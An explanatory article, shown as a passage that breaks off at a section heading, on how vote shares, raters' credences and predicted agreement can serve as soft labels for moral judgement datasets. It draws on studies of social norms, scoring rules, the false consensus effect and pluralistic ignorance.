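# Predicted Agreement and Credences as Soft Labels for Moral Judgements

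## Three questions a rater can be asked about a moral scenario

A moral judgement dataset pairs short descriptions of conduct with labels that record how people judge it. Researchers use such datasets to study moral opinion, and developers use them to train and test AI models that give moral advice or predict what people will find acceptable. The labels come from raters, who may be paid crowd workers, experts or members of an online forum. Most projects ask each rater for a verdict on the act. A rater can also estimate what share of other people would give that verdict, or state how sure she is that it is correct. Both answers are percentages, and either can serve as a label.

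Take one scenario: someone reads a partner's messages because they suspect cheating. A rater can face three questions about it.

1. Is it wrong?
2. What share of people would say it is wrong?
3. How confident are you that it is wrong?

Suppose that a hundred raters answer all three questions. Sixty say "wrong" and forty say "acceptable". Their estimates of the share who would say "wrong" average 72%, and their confidence that the action is wrong averages 65%. These figures are invented, but researchers do ask such questions. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a large collection of everyday social norms, asked crowd workers "What portion of people probably agree that" a given norm holds. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses respondents' votes, their predictions of how others vote and, in some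 cases, their confidence in their own votes.

That last wording differs slightly from question 3. A rater who votes "acceptable" and is 80% confident in her vote is 20% confident that the act is wrong. Anyone who averages confidence across raters has to first convert the answers to confidence in the same verdict, or the average is meaningless.

### What each number is about

A rater's *own verdict* is her answer to "is it wrong?" The *vote share* is the measured fraction of raters who give a particular answer to that question, here 60% for "wrong". It is a fact about these hundred people, and about the wider public to the extent that the raters resemble it. A miscount or a skewed sample could make the figure misleading. An argument about privacy might change some votes the next time, but it would not make this figure misleading.

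*Predicted agreement* is a rater's estimate of the share of a named population that would give a certain verdict. The average of 72% here describes raters' beliefs about that population. A poll could check these estimates, and a rater can be right without sharing the population's moral views. For example, an anthropologist may predict a village's verdicts very well and reject most of them. The question should name the population because "people" might mean the other ninety-nine raters, the adults of one country or everyone alive, and an estimate of 72% could be too high for one of these and too low for another.

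A *credence* is the probability a rater gives to a verdict being correct or to a stated outcome occurring. A rater with a credence of 65% that reading the messages is wrong may be unsure about the facts, such as how good the grounds for suspicion were, or about the morals, such as whether good grounds excuse the act at all. We can't tell which from the number alone. Credences in stated outcomes are easier to handle because somebody can check the outcome. For example, convening a second panel would show whether a majority of it votes "wrong", but no comparable procedure settles whether the act is wrong.

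### Why no figure fixes another

A 60% vote and a 65% average credence are close in value, but they measure different things and can differ widely. In an example from *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), every rater is 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the first answer, so its vote share is 100% while its average credence is 51%.

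In the running scenario, the same arithmetic shows that the vote share only loosely constrains the average credence. Assume that raters vote "wrong" exactly when their credence in "wrong" is above one half. If the sixty who did so are all barely above one half and the other forty are certain that the act is fine, the average credence is just over 30%. If the sixty are certain that it is wrong and the forty are just below one half, the average is just under 80%. A 60% vote is compatible with any average in between. The average of 65% could come from a divided group, in which the sixty average 95% and the forty average 20%, or from a hesitant one, in which the sixty average 77% and the forty average 47%. The second group is much closer to agreement, although both have the same vote share and average credence.

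Predicted agreement is tied even less closely to a rater's own vote than her credence is, because it concerns other people. A rater may be 95% confident that reading the messages is wrong but predict that only 30% will call it wrong, because she believes most people excuse it. Another may vote "acceptable" but predict that 85% will call it wrong, because she thinks she is unusually relaxed about privacy. In the running scenario, the average prediction is twelve points above the vote share, but it could as easily have been below it with the same votes and credences.

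A rater who learns the vote share need not adopt it as her credence. McCoy and Prelec make this point for questions that have a correct answer, where 60% of respondents may vote for a false option that perhaps 80% would have voted for had it been true. Whether a 60% vote is evidence for or against an option depends on how people would have voted had the truth been different, and the vote count does not contain that information.

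### Hard and soft labels

A *hard label* is a single answer for each item, often the majority answer. For the running scenario, the hard label is "wrong". A *soft label* is a probability distribution over the possible answers for an item, used as a training or evaluation target. With two possible answers, the soft label is a pair of numbers that add up to one.

Raters' answers can yield a soft label in more than one way. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, distinguish labels that a project builds implicitly, by counting ordinary votes, from labels that it builds explicitly, by asking raters for probabilities. Collins and colleagues, who worked with ambiguous photographs of animals and vehicles, write both as averages. Let M be the number of raters. Let v be 1 for a rater who votes "wrong" and 0 for one who does not, and let p be a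 rater's credence in "wrong". Then:

- from votes, the probability of "wrong" is (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M = 0.60;
- from credences, it is (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M = 0.65.

The formulas agree when every rater is certain, because each p is then 0 or 1 and equals the vote. Otherwise, the vote-based label rounds each p to 0 or 1 before averaging. Averaging the raters' predictions of agreement gives a third soft label, 0.72. The scenario therefore has one majority label but three soft labels: 60/40, 65/35 and 72/28. In a data file, each soft label is just a number between 0 and 1 next to a sentence, so a user can't tell which question the raters answered unless the documentation records it.

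The majority label discards how much raters disagree. In a second scenario, someone posts a partner's private messages online for a laugh, and 98 of a hundred raters say "wrong". This item and the running scenario both get the hard label "wrong", even though forty raters disagreed with that label in the running scenario and only two did here. According to *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a paper on hate speech detection, majority voting on subjective tasks can lose vital information about disagreement and make a model overconfident.

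The hard label is also less stable than it looks. Many projects can afford only a handful of raters per item. If five people are drawn at random from a population that divides 60/40 on the running scenario, most of them will say "acceptable", the minority view, about 32% of the time. For the 98/2 item, the chance that most of the five hold the minority view is about one in 13,000. A dataset of hard labels doesn't record this difference in reliability.

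People who build moral datasets have further reasons to want graded labels, which depend on how they interpret disagreement. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) separates two common interpretations, that raters hold diverse beliefs and that there is a single true label of which their answers are noisy estimates. Someone who thinks disagreement is noise can still use a soft label as a sign that an item is hard. But if disagreement reflects diverse beliefs, the forty who said "acceptable" made no mistake, and a label that drops their answers misdescribes the item. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) take this view in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which uses personal dilemmas collected from an online advice forum. They kept every individual verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", where earlier projects had usually kept only the majority's, because moral dilemmas rarely have one correct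 answer and people presumably want advice most in the contested cases. The label does not determine what an adviser ought to do with a 60/40 case.

Credences and predicted shares also have a practical advantage, because they can give fine-grained soft labels with fewer raters. Each vote is 0 or 1, so a soft label based on five votes can take only six values, while even a single credence or predicted share can take intermediate values. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* uses raters' self-reported confidence to make soft labels from a small pool of people.

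### Rewarding an honest number

A rater asked for a percentage may answer carelessly, or shade the number towards what sounds confident or respectable. One remedy is to pay for accuracy, but the obvious payment scheme rewards exaggeration. Suppose a rater believes 72% of the public would say "wrong". The organiser asks a randomly chosen member of the public for a verdict, then pays the rater in proportion to the probability she gave that verdict. If she reports 72%, she expects 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.60. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.72.

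A *proper scoring rule* pays or scores raters for a stated probability so that their expected payment or score is highest when they report honestly. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected payment or score. The logarithmic score is the standard example. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents it as a payment equal to the natural logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the actual outcome, whereas the naive scheme pays the probability itself. The table gives the results for the rater who believes 72%.

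| Reported share for "wrong" | Score if the person says "wrong" | Score if the person says "acceptable" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.624 |
| 72% | −0.329 | −1.273 | −0.593 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.721 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The honest report has the best expected score. Exaggerating to 90% gains a little if the person says "wrong" and loses a lot if the person does not. A report of 100% risks an infinite penalty, because it gives probability zero to something that may happen. The scores are all zero or negative, but the rule stays proper if the organiser multiplies them by a positive constant and adds a fixed fee. Some writers, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty to minimise, which is equivalent.

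The guarantee holds only if the rater cares about nothing but her expected score, so a strong dislike of risk can undermine it. More importantly for moral questions, the organiser needs something to check the report against. Predicted agreement can be checked against one more verdict from the public, but no later observation settles a credence that the act is wrong or the rater's own verdict. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews methods for such cases, which score a report against other people's reports. The best known, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted.

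### The distance between two soft labels

Once labels are distributions, "right" and "wrong" no longer describe how one label compares with another, and some measure of distance has to take their place. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, zero when they are equal. For a reference distribution P and a second distribution Q, the formula takes each possible answer, multiplies its probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and adds up the results:

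D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

With the vote share of 60/40 as P and the average prediction of 72/28 as Q, this gives

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.72) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.28) = −0.1094 + 0.1427 ≈ 0.033.

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The 0.033 is also a difference in expected logarithmic score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) defines a divergence for any proper scoring rule as the extra penalty expected for quoting Q when P is the truth. For the logarithmic score, this is the KL divergence. If the public divides 60/40, a rater who reports 60% has an expected score of −0.673 and one who reports 72% has −0.706, which is a difference of 0.033.

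The distance of 0.033 nats from the 60/40 vote share to the average prediction is easier to interpret alongside other distances. From the vote share to the credence label of 65/35 is about 0.005 nats. From 60/40 to 98/2 is about 0.90 nats, some twenty-seven times the distance to the average prediction, yet both splits get the same majority label. Two labels can be close and still measure different things. If the average credence had been exactly 60%, its distance from the vote share would have been zero, but it would still have described how sure people were, not how they voted.

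KL divergence is also not symmetric. With 72/28 as the reference and 60/40 as the second distribution, it is about 0.031, which is only slightly different from the value with the two swapped. The difference can be much larger. With 60/40 as the reference and the hard label "wrong" (100/0) as the second distribution, the divergence is infinite, because the hard label gives no probability to an answer that forty raters chose. With those two swapped, it is ln(1/0.60), or about 0.51.

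## Asking what share of people would agree

*Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset by Forbes and colleagues, contains 292,000 "rules of thumb", one-sentence norms that crowd workers wrote after reading about an everyday situation. For the situation "wanting to call cops on my neighbors", one norm is "It is expected that you report crimes." Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, how good or bad the act is according to the rule, and how strong the social pressure to comply is.

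Workers estimated what portion of people "probably agree" with a rule by choosing one of five answers: "almost no one" (around 1%), 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90%, or "universally true" (above 99%). A worker who thinks that 65% of people object to reading a partner's messages has no matching answer. She has to choose either about 50% or 75–90%, which moves her estimate by at least ten points.

### Dissent and prediction in one answer

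Workers could not enter their own moral judgement on the form. When they recorded how good or bad an act was, they copied the judgement already in the rule. A worker given the rule "It's wrong to read your partner's messages" had to enter a negative judgement even if she saw nothing wrong with reading them. She could express her disagreement only by answering that few people would agree with the rule.

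The answer can therefore reflect both the worker's prediction of what others think and her own view. A worker who picks "about 50%" may believe that the public is evenly split, or she may believe that most people accept the rule but mark it down because she doesn't. Even a worker who tries only to predict may drift towards her own view because of the false consensus effect. Researchers can't tell these cases apart afterwards without a record of her own verdict.

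In one analysis, Forbes and colleagues combined the two answers by multiplying the judgement, on a five-step scale from −2 for "very bad" to +2 for "very good", by the agreement answer, with the five bins numbered 0 to 4. The product runs from −8 to +8. They attached a caveat to it, which it needs because very different pairs of answers can produce the same score. An act that is very bad according to a rule, with about half of people agreeing, scores −2 × 2 = −4. An act that is merely bad, with everyone agreeing, also scores −1 × 4 = −4. A score of zero can come from a neutral judgement that everyone shares or from a harsh one that almost nobody does.

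Forbes and colleagues also trained language models to produce rules together with their attributes, and the models scored low on predicted agreement. The cause could be a weakness in the models or inconsistency in the labels, since two careful workers can answer differently about the same rule, especially if they have different groups of people in mind.

Some of the variation between workers is systematic. In a separate test, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women predicted more agreement than men, and urban workers predicted more than other workers. The question didn't specify whose agreement to predict, so an urban worker may have been estimating agreement among city dwellers and a rural worker among country people, and both may have been right. The groups may instead hold different beliefs about the same public.

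### Predicting what a named group would say

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked American annotators how offensive they found a comment, and then how offensive they thought a specific group, people of a different political identity, would find it. They call the second answer "vicarious offense". Offensiveness isn't quite the same as wrongness, but the same design can be applied directly to moral verdicts. It also has an advantage over *Social Chemistry 101*, because every group gave its own answers and the researchers could check the predictions against them.

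The 2,310 comments came from the YouTube pages of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 were on general topics, 600 contained the word "gun" and 600 contained "abortion". About 20 annotators labelled each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. The final pool of annotators had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents.

Weerasooriya and colleagues took the majority answer within each group and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their figures help show whether it is useful to ask annotators for predictions. A project that wants to know what Democrats find offensive but has only Republican annotators can use either the Republicans' own answers or their predictions about Democrats. The table shows how well each matches the target group's own answers.

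| Annotators and target group | General: own answers | General: predictions | Abortion: own answers | Abortion: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans on Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents on Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats on Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents on Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans on Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
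| Democrats on Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

On general comments, the predictions did about as well as the annotators' own answers, slightly better in three rows and slightly worse in two. On abortion, they did worse in every row. Republicans' and Independents' own answers about which abortion comments were offensive agreed with a kappa of 0.36, but when each group tried to predict the other's answers, kappa fell by at least half. This may be because the annotators exaggerated how much the other group differed from them, but kappa alone can't confirm that, since it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

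The predictors often agreed with one another when they were wrong. Republicans and Independents had a kappa of 0.57 when predicting which abortion comments Democrats would find offensive, the highest figure in the study's comparison of human groups, yet neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' answers better than chance. From a milder case on general topics, Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that a pool of moderators made up only of Democrats and Independents would be fairly consistent about what offends Republicans and could still be wrong. Many projects treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but raters who make the same predictions may just share a stereotype.

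These results may make the predictors look worse than they were. A group's majority could rest on six or seven people, so the target was noisy. On the gun comments, no two groups agreed better than chance even in their own answers, which left little for a predictor to get right. The annotators also earned 10 cents per comment whether or not their predictions were accurate. And they predicted a typical reaction rather than a share, so an annotator who thought Republicans would split 55/45 over a comment had no way to report that.

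### Paying raters to match each other

Economists who study social norms have long worried that raters won't try if they have no reason to, so they often pay for accuracy. The most widely used method comes from Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They define a social norm as a collective perception of how appropriate an action is, and they measure it with a game in which participants try to give the same answer as everyone else. Their main experiment had 199 participants from three American universities.

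1. Participants read about a person, "Individual A", who has a choice to make. In one version, A has $10 and can give any whole number of dollars to B, who has nothing. Economists call this the dictator game.
2. They learn how they can earn a bonus. At the end, the experimenter will pick one situation and one action at random and find the most common rating of that action in the session. Everyone who gave that rating receives an extra $5 or $10, depending on the site.
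3. They rate every action open to A as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might have converged on it just because it was in the middle.
4. The researchers code the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

Krupka and Weber tested whether the method detects differences in norms by giving other participants a "bully" version, in which A and B start with $5 each and A may take money as well as give it. The possible final sums are the same in both versions. If A ends up with $8 and B with $2, A has given $2 in the standard version and taken $3 in the bully version. Giving $2 had an average rating of −0.44 and was most often rated "somewhat inappropriate". Taking $3 had an average rating of −0.67 and was most often rated "very inappropriate". Participants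 thus distinguished between two acts with the same outcome, as people do in ordinary moral judgement.

### Why the most common answer is not a share

The bonus depends only on which answer is most common. In the scenario about the partner's messages, a rater has the best chance of winning it by answering "wrong", whether they think 55% or 98% of people would say "wrong". Suppose all hundred raters correctly believe that 60% of people would say "wrong" and 40% would find the act acceptable. If they are all trying to win the bonus, all hundred answer "wrong". A soft label made from these answers would be 100/0, whereas averaging the raters' predicted shares would have given 60% for "wrong".

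When raters try to give the most common answer, variation in their answers mainly shows that they disagree about which answer that is. For giving away all $10 in the standard game, 43% of Krupka and Weber's participants chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate". These ratings could arise because people are divided over such generosity, or because they broadly agree about it without knowing that they do.

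Another difference is that the other players are also trying to match, so their answers may not be their own verdicts. If most members of a group see nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages, but each believes that the others condemn it, everyone will answer "wrong" and collect the bonus. The game then yields a norm that few of them personally endorse. This could count as a success for Krupka and Weber, who set out to measure collective perceptions, but it would be a serious error in a dataset meant to record what people think of the act.

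Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao proposed a two-stage method in 2009 that avoids the circularity. In the first stage, people report their own view of what is appropriate, without any bonus. In the second, participants earn money by predicting those reports, so the target is fixed before anyone guesses. Descriptions of the second stage differ. *Measuring Norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2022) describes participants predicting the distribution of the first-stage answers, while *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) describes them guessing the most common answer. Only predicting the distribution gives a predicted share.

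The first stage is the weak point because people's reports can't be checked, so they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Second-stage participants who expect this will predict the respectable answers. Aycinena and colleagues devote their paper to this problem.

### Does the method change the answer?

Huffman and colleagues compared the approaches in one experiment. In January 2024 they recruited 751 Americans, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, through the online survey platform Prolific. They assigned each participant to one of five conditions. Participants rated the eleven actions in either the standard or the bully game on Krupka and Weber's four-point scale. In the paid conditions, participants earned $2 on top of the $3 fee for a match on one randomly chosen action.

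| Condition | Participants | What counts as a good answer | Bonus for a match | Average incorrect on comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 151 | The participant's own rating of social appropriateness | No | 0.07 |
| Second stage, paid | 153 | The evaluators' most common rating | Yes | 0.16 |
| Second stage, unpaid | 148 | The evaluators' most common rating | No | 0.24 |
| Krupka–Weber, paid | 152 | The most common rating among fellow players | Yes | 0.39 |
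| Krupka–Weber, unpaid | 147 | The most common rating among fellow players | No | 0.55 |

In all five conditions, participants rated taking as less appropriate than giving when the outcome was the same, which reproduced the main result of 2013. For outcomes that left A with more than B, the gap was 0.43 points among the evaluators but 0.22 in the paid coordination game, on a scale two points long. Huffman and colleagues suggest that players who are unsure what others will choose rely on the dollar amounts, which are the same in both versions, and so focus less on whether A gives or takes.

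Payment had no statistically detectable effect on the average ratings. In the coordination game, the estimated effects ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 across the two versions and two groups of outcomes. The standard errors were 0.06 to 0.09, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

About half of the participants in the two Krupka–Weber conditions got the comprehension question wrong at the first attempt, compared with fewer than one in ten evaluators. The original wording may be partly responsible, because it asks participants what they believe and then pays them for matching others. But it can't explain all the errors, since participants made more of them in the unpaid version, which asked outright for the most common rating. Perhaps the mention of a bonus helped people notice that the task was about other people's answers. Huffman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap largely to uncertainty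 about what others would do, and less to confusion.

They also tested which ratings best predict what people do, using the choices of 106 students who had played the two games for real money in Krupka and Weber's original study. They assumed that players care about both money and appropriateness, fitted a model with each set of ratings, and compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The evaluators' direct ratings scored best at 417.8, followed by the paid coordination game at 419.6. The other three conditions scored between 421.3 and 422.5. A lead of less than two points is weak evidence, and it comes from one small group of students.

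Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough ranked the methods differently in a separate paper, also titled *Measuring Norms*. They compared the coordination game, the two-stage method and a new scoring method that elicits a participant's full distribution of beliefs about others' views. They used three versions of the dictator game with different starting sums, but not the bully game. Huffman and colleagues report that the coordination game predicted behaviour best in this comparison. The scores in Huffman's own comparison were close, so the two findings are better read as a sign that the ranking depends on the game than as a contradiction. Neither finding shows which method best estimates the share of people who hold a view, because both concern how well the methods predict behaviour.

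Huffman and colleagues asked the evaluators what was *socially* appropriate, defined as what most people agree is correct or ethical, so each evaluator was already consulting her sense of public opinion and not giving purely her own verdict. This may help explain why the evaluators' answers resembled the predictions so closely, and it gives reason to doubt that direct ratings would do as well on a divisive question. Huffman and colleagues warn against using direct ratings where norms are controversial, partly because there is no way to pay raters for honesty.

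### When the wording seems not to matter

*On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2025) varied the instructions more finely. It recruited 1,228 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, and gave them the standard dictator game in one of six treatments. Four treatments paid $0.75 for matching the most common rating and differed in how often participants saw a reminder of the bonus. One of these four also removed the conflict by asking what most people think. The other two treatments offered no bonus. One asked for participants' own ratings, and the other asked what they thought most others would say.

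The average ratings were nearly the same throughout. The only significant differences appeared when the instructions asked what most people think, and only for gifts of $0 to $3. These differences did not recur in a second run of the experiment, and they disappeared among participants who could recall how their pay worked, which many could not. In the first run, 52% correctly recalled whether they had been asked for their own belief or for most people's, about what guessing would produce. Compulsory comprehension questions raised this to 69% in the second run, but the ratings still did not change.

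König-Kersting explains that most people's own views about splitting $10 match what they think others believe, so even a participant who misreads the question gives the same answer. The dictator game is therefore a poor place to look for differences between people's own verdicts and predicted agreement, and the result doesn't show that a project can ask either question. The average ratings in his study also covered an unusually narrow range, from −0.10 to 0.56, where other studies typically find a range from about −0.80 to 0.90, and this left less room for a difference to show.

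People's own views do differ from their predictions of others' views when their norms depart from those around them. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) studied tipping and punctuality with 155 students at an American business school, 46 of them born abroad. Each student rated possible tips for a $10 lunch three times, once to match a random student at the university, once to match one born in the same country, and once to state a personal belief. The foreign-born students' preferred tip averaged 15.6%, about one percentage point below their guess at the university's norm. American-born students showed no significant difference between the two.

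Naming a different group had a larger effect. Students from countries with lower tipping norms put the most appropriate tip about three points higher when trying to match fellow students' answers than when trying to match those of compatriots. Across the whole sample, students' answers about their home countries correlated moderately with travel guides (0.40). The punctuality results followed the expected direction less clearly, and most were not statistically significant. But the same people rated the same acts minutes apart, so the change in reference group is the natural explanation for the tipping result.

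### Choices for a labelling project

The case for naming the population is stronger than the case for any other design choice here. *When in Rome* shows that the reference group can change a rater's answer. But naming a group doesn't make raters good at predicting its views, as the abortion comments showed. Researchers who can recruit members of the group and ask for their own verdicts should hesitate before asking outsiders to guess.

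None of these studies compared bins with a slider. Bins are quick to answer and don't ask raters for more precision than they may have, but gaps between bins cause errors that averaging doesn't always remove. If half the raters choose "about 50%" and half choose "75–90%", taking the middle of each bin gives an average of about 66%. But if every rater believes the share is 60% and rounds to the nearest bin, the average is 50%, however many raters there are. A slider from 0 to 100 avoids this error. Krupka and Weber had a good reason to offer only four ratings, since players find it harder to match each other on a longer scale, but that doesn't apply to raters estimating a share.

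A project that wants only a hard label can ask raters for the most common answer. A soft label needs each rater's estimate of the share of people who would agree, or of the full distribution if there are more than two possible answers. Raters should estimate the verdicts people give when speaking for themselves. The coordination game doesn't provide shares or distributions, and raters in it aren't estimating those verdicts.

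Huffman and colleagues and König-Kersting found little sign that a bonus for accuracy changes average ratings. Both used small sums and a question on which few people have anything to hide, so their results are weak evidence about raters who would like their own side of a moral dispute to look popular. Such a bonus also requires a sample of real verdicts from the named population, which can cost more than the bonus. The vicarious offence study could have paid a bonus without this extra cost, because each political group had already supplied the answers that the other two were trying to predict.

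## How accurate predicted shares are, and when they beat counting votes

Suppose a rater estimates that 72% of people would call it wrong to read a partner's messages, and the true figure is 60%. If some raters guess too high and others too low, their errors tend to cancel out as more guesses are averaged into the label. But the label will still be too high, even with a thousand raters, if everyone guesses too high for the same reason. Research on how people estimate public opinion has found both kinds of error.

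### The pull of one's own view

The best-known error is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who do not. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) named the effect and tested it. In one study, 320 Stanford University students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it in court. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and then said what they would do themselves. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it too, while students who rejected it estimated 48.5%.

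A later study replaced the stories with a real request. The experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 62.2% of students would agree, and those who refused estimated 33.0%. Of the 80 students, 60% agreed, so here only the refusers' estimate was far off. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report in *False Consensus Effect* that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found a moderate effect overall. They also describe recent work in which lobbyists' and journalists' estimates of public opinion were in line with their own views.

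The effect can make individual guesses very wrong but leave their average nearly right. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%. If buyers also made up 42% of the guessers, the average guess was about 46%, only four points too high, because the buyers' overestimates and the non-buyers' underestimates mostly cancelled out.

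### A sample of one

Ross and his co-authors saw the effect as a bias because the two groups cannot both be right. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that people can reason well and still be wrong. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates an argument he had been making for ten years. Two people want to know the proportion of blue chips in a bag. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one. They should give different estimates, although at least one estimate must be wrong. A rater's own moral view is like the chip, because she belongs to the population whose views she is estimating.

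The size of the legitimate difference follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the share of the public that would say "wrong". A rater who has no idea what people think might treat every value of t between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), which gives an expected share of 1/2. She then observes one member of the public, herself, who says "wrong". That observation has probability t, so high values of t become more plausible and low values less so. The probability density, which was 1 everywhere, becomes 2t, and the new expected share is

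∫ t × 2t dt = 2/3, with t running from 0 to 1.

If she says "acceptable", the density becomes 2(1 − t) and the expected share of "wrong" falls to 1/3. More generally, a person who starts from a uniform prior and sees k "wrong" answers among n people should expect a share of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Two raters who hold opposite views and have no other evidence should therefore differ by 33 points. The gaps in the Stanford stories (17 points) and the sandwich-board study (29 points) were both smaller, so their size alone can't show that the students reasoned badly.

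Dawes argues that even one opinion is evidence about what millions of people think, which many find hard to accept. His reason is that if the first observation should not change an estimate, neither should the second or the third, and a sample of 100,000 would be worthless too. A rater's own opinion is still evidence even though she is not a random draw from the public. She would presumably learn something from another student's answer, and Dawes sees no reason why her own should be less informative.

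He also cites evidence that projection makes people more accurate. Students in Oregon predicted how most students at Berkeley had answered items on a personality questionnaire. Predictions that matched a student's own answer were fairly accurate, but those that differed from it had no accuracy. This makes sense because a randomly chosen person is more likely to be in the majority than outside it.

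### Too much weight on oneself

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept that some projection is rational and ask whether people project more than the evidence warrants. In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many of the Stanford students had agreed. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, and estimated again. They gave further estimates after learning of three, and finally twenty, participants who had all agreed.

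A rater's own view should matter less as she learns about more people. With twenty observations, changing one from "agreed" to "refused" moves the expected share from 21/22 to 20/22, or about 4.5 points. The students who would have worn the sign initially gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After they heard about twenty others, the gap was still 14.9 points.

Krueger and Clement gave another 97 students the same task with chips in an urn. After seeing a single blue chip, 75% of them kept their original estimate of 50%, when they should have raised it to 67%. People apparently ignore a single chip as evidence but rely heavily on themselves as a sample of one. This makes it hard to see the false consensus effect as statistical reasoning, even where the resulting estimate happens to be about right.

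A second experiment compared how much weight students gave to their own answer and to somebody else's. The students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. Each answer is one observation, so the two should count equally. But the students' own answers moved their final estimates of how many students agreed by 21.2 points, and the other student's answer moved them by 9.5. Dawes concedes that overweighting one's own answer in this way is a genuine false consensus effect.

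A third experiment produced the most discouraging result for a labelling project. In it, 122 students estimated what share of American adults would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves. Agreement ranged from 21% to 80% in national data. On every statement, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than students who did not. Neither warning students about this bias nor showing them the correct figure after each guess reduced it, although showing the correct figures lowered the average error from about 22 points to about 19.

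The students also had little idea which statements were more popular. The correlation between a student's estimates and the true figures averaged 0.07, and it dropped to almost zero once Krueger and Clement controlled for the student's own answers, so the little accuracy there was came from projection. This may not carry over to moral judgements, since the statements were about personality and students may know less about American adults than about their peers. Still, it raises the possibility that a rater's prediction largely reflects her own vote.

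### Errors that everyone shares

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a group's shared mistake about what most of its members think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found it in Saudi Arabia on a question close to a moral verdict. In an anonymous survey of 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men attended sessions of thirty people from the same area, and the average participant knew fifteen of the other twenty-nine. They could then earn money by guessing how the others in their session had answered, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national sample of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% guessed too low.

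The men seem to have answered the direct question honestly, rather than hiding their disapproval to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bursztyn and his co-authors tested this by giving some men in the national sample a list of policy positions and asking only how many they supported. Half of the lists included women working and half did not, and the difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% supported it. Misperceptions were much larger among men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and very small among those who often did.

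The share of people who guess too low can make the problem sound worse than it is. A man who guesses 80% when the true share is 82% counts as guessing too low, and a share that high leaves much more room for errors below it than above it. In the Riyadh sessions, supporters guessed 6.7 points too low on average and opponents guessed 11 points too low. The false consensus effect made the opponents' error larger.

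The shared error is larger on climate change. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country. The poll also asked whether people in the respondent's country should try to fight global warming, which is more like a moral judgement, and 86% said yes. It didn't ask people to guess that share, so the 26-point gap was measured only for willingness to give money and may not hold for judgements about what people should do.

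The direction of the error varies by subject. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a 1968 study in which most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Prentice and Miller's 1993 surveys at Princeton, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs, found that students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. Adding a fixed number of points to every prediction therefore can't correct for pluralistic ignorance.

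### Estimates pulled towards the middle

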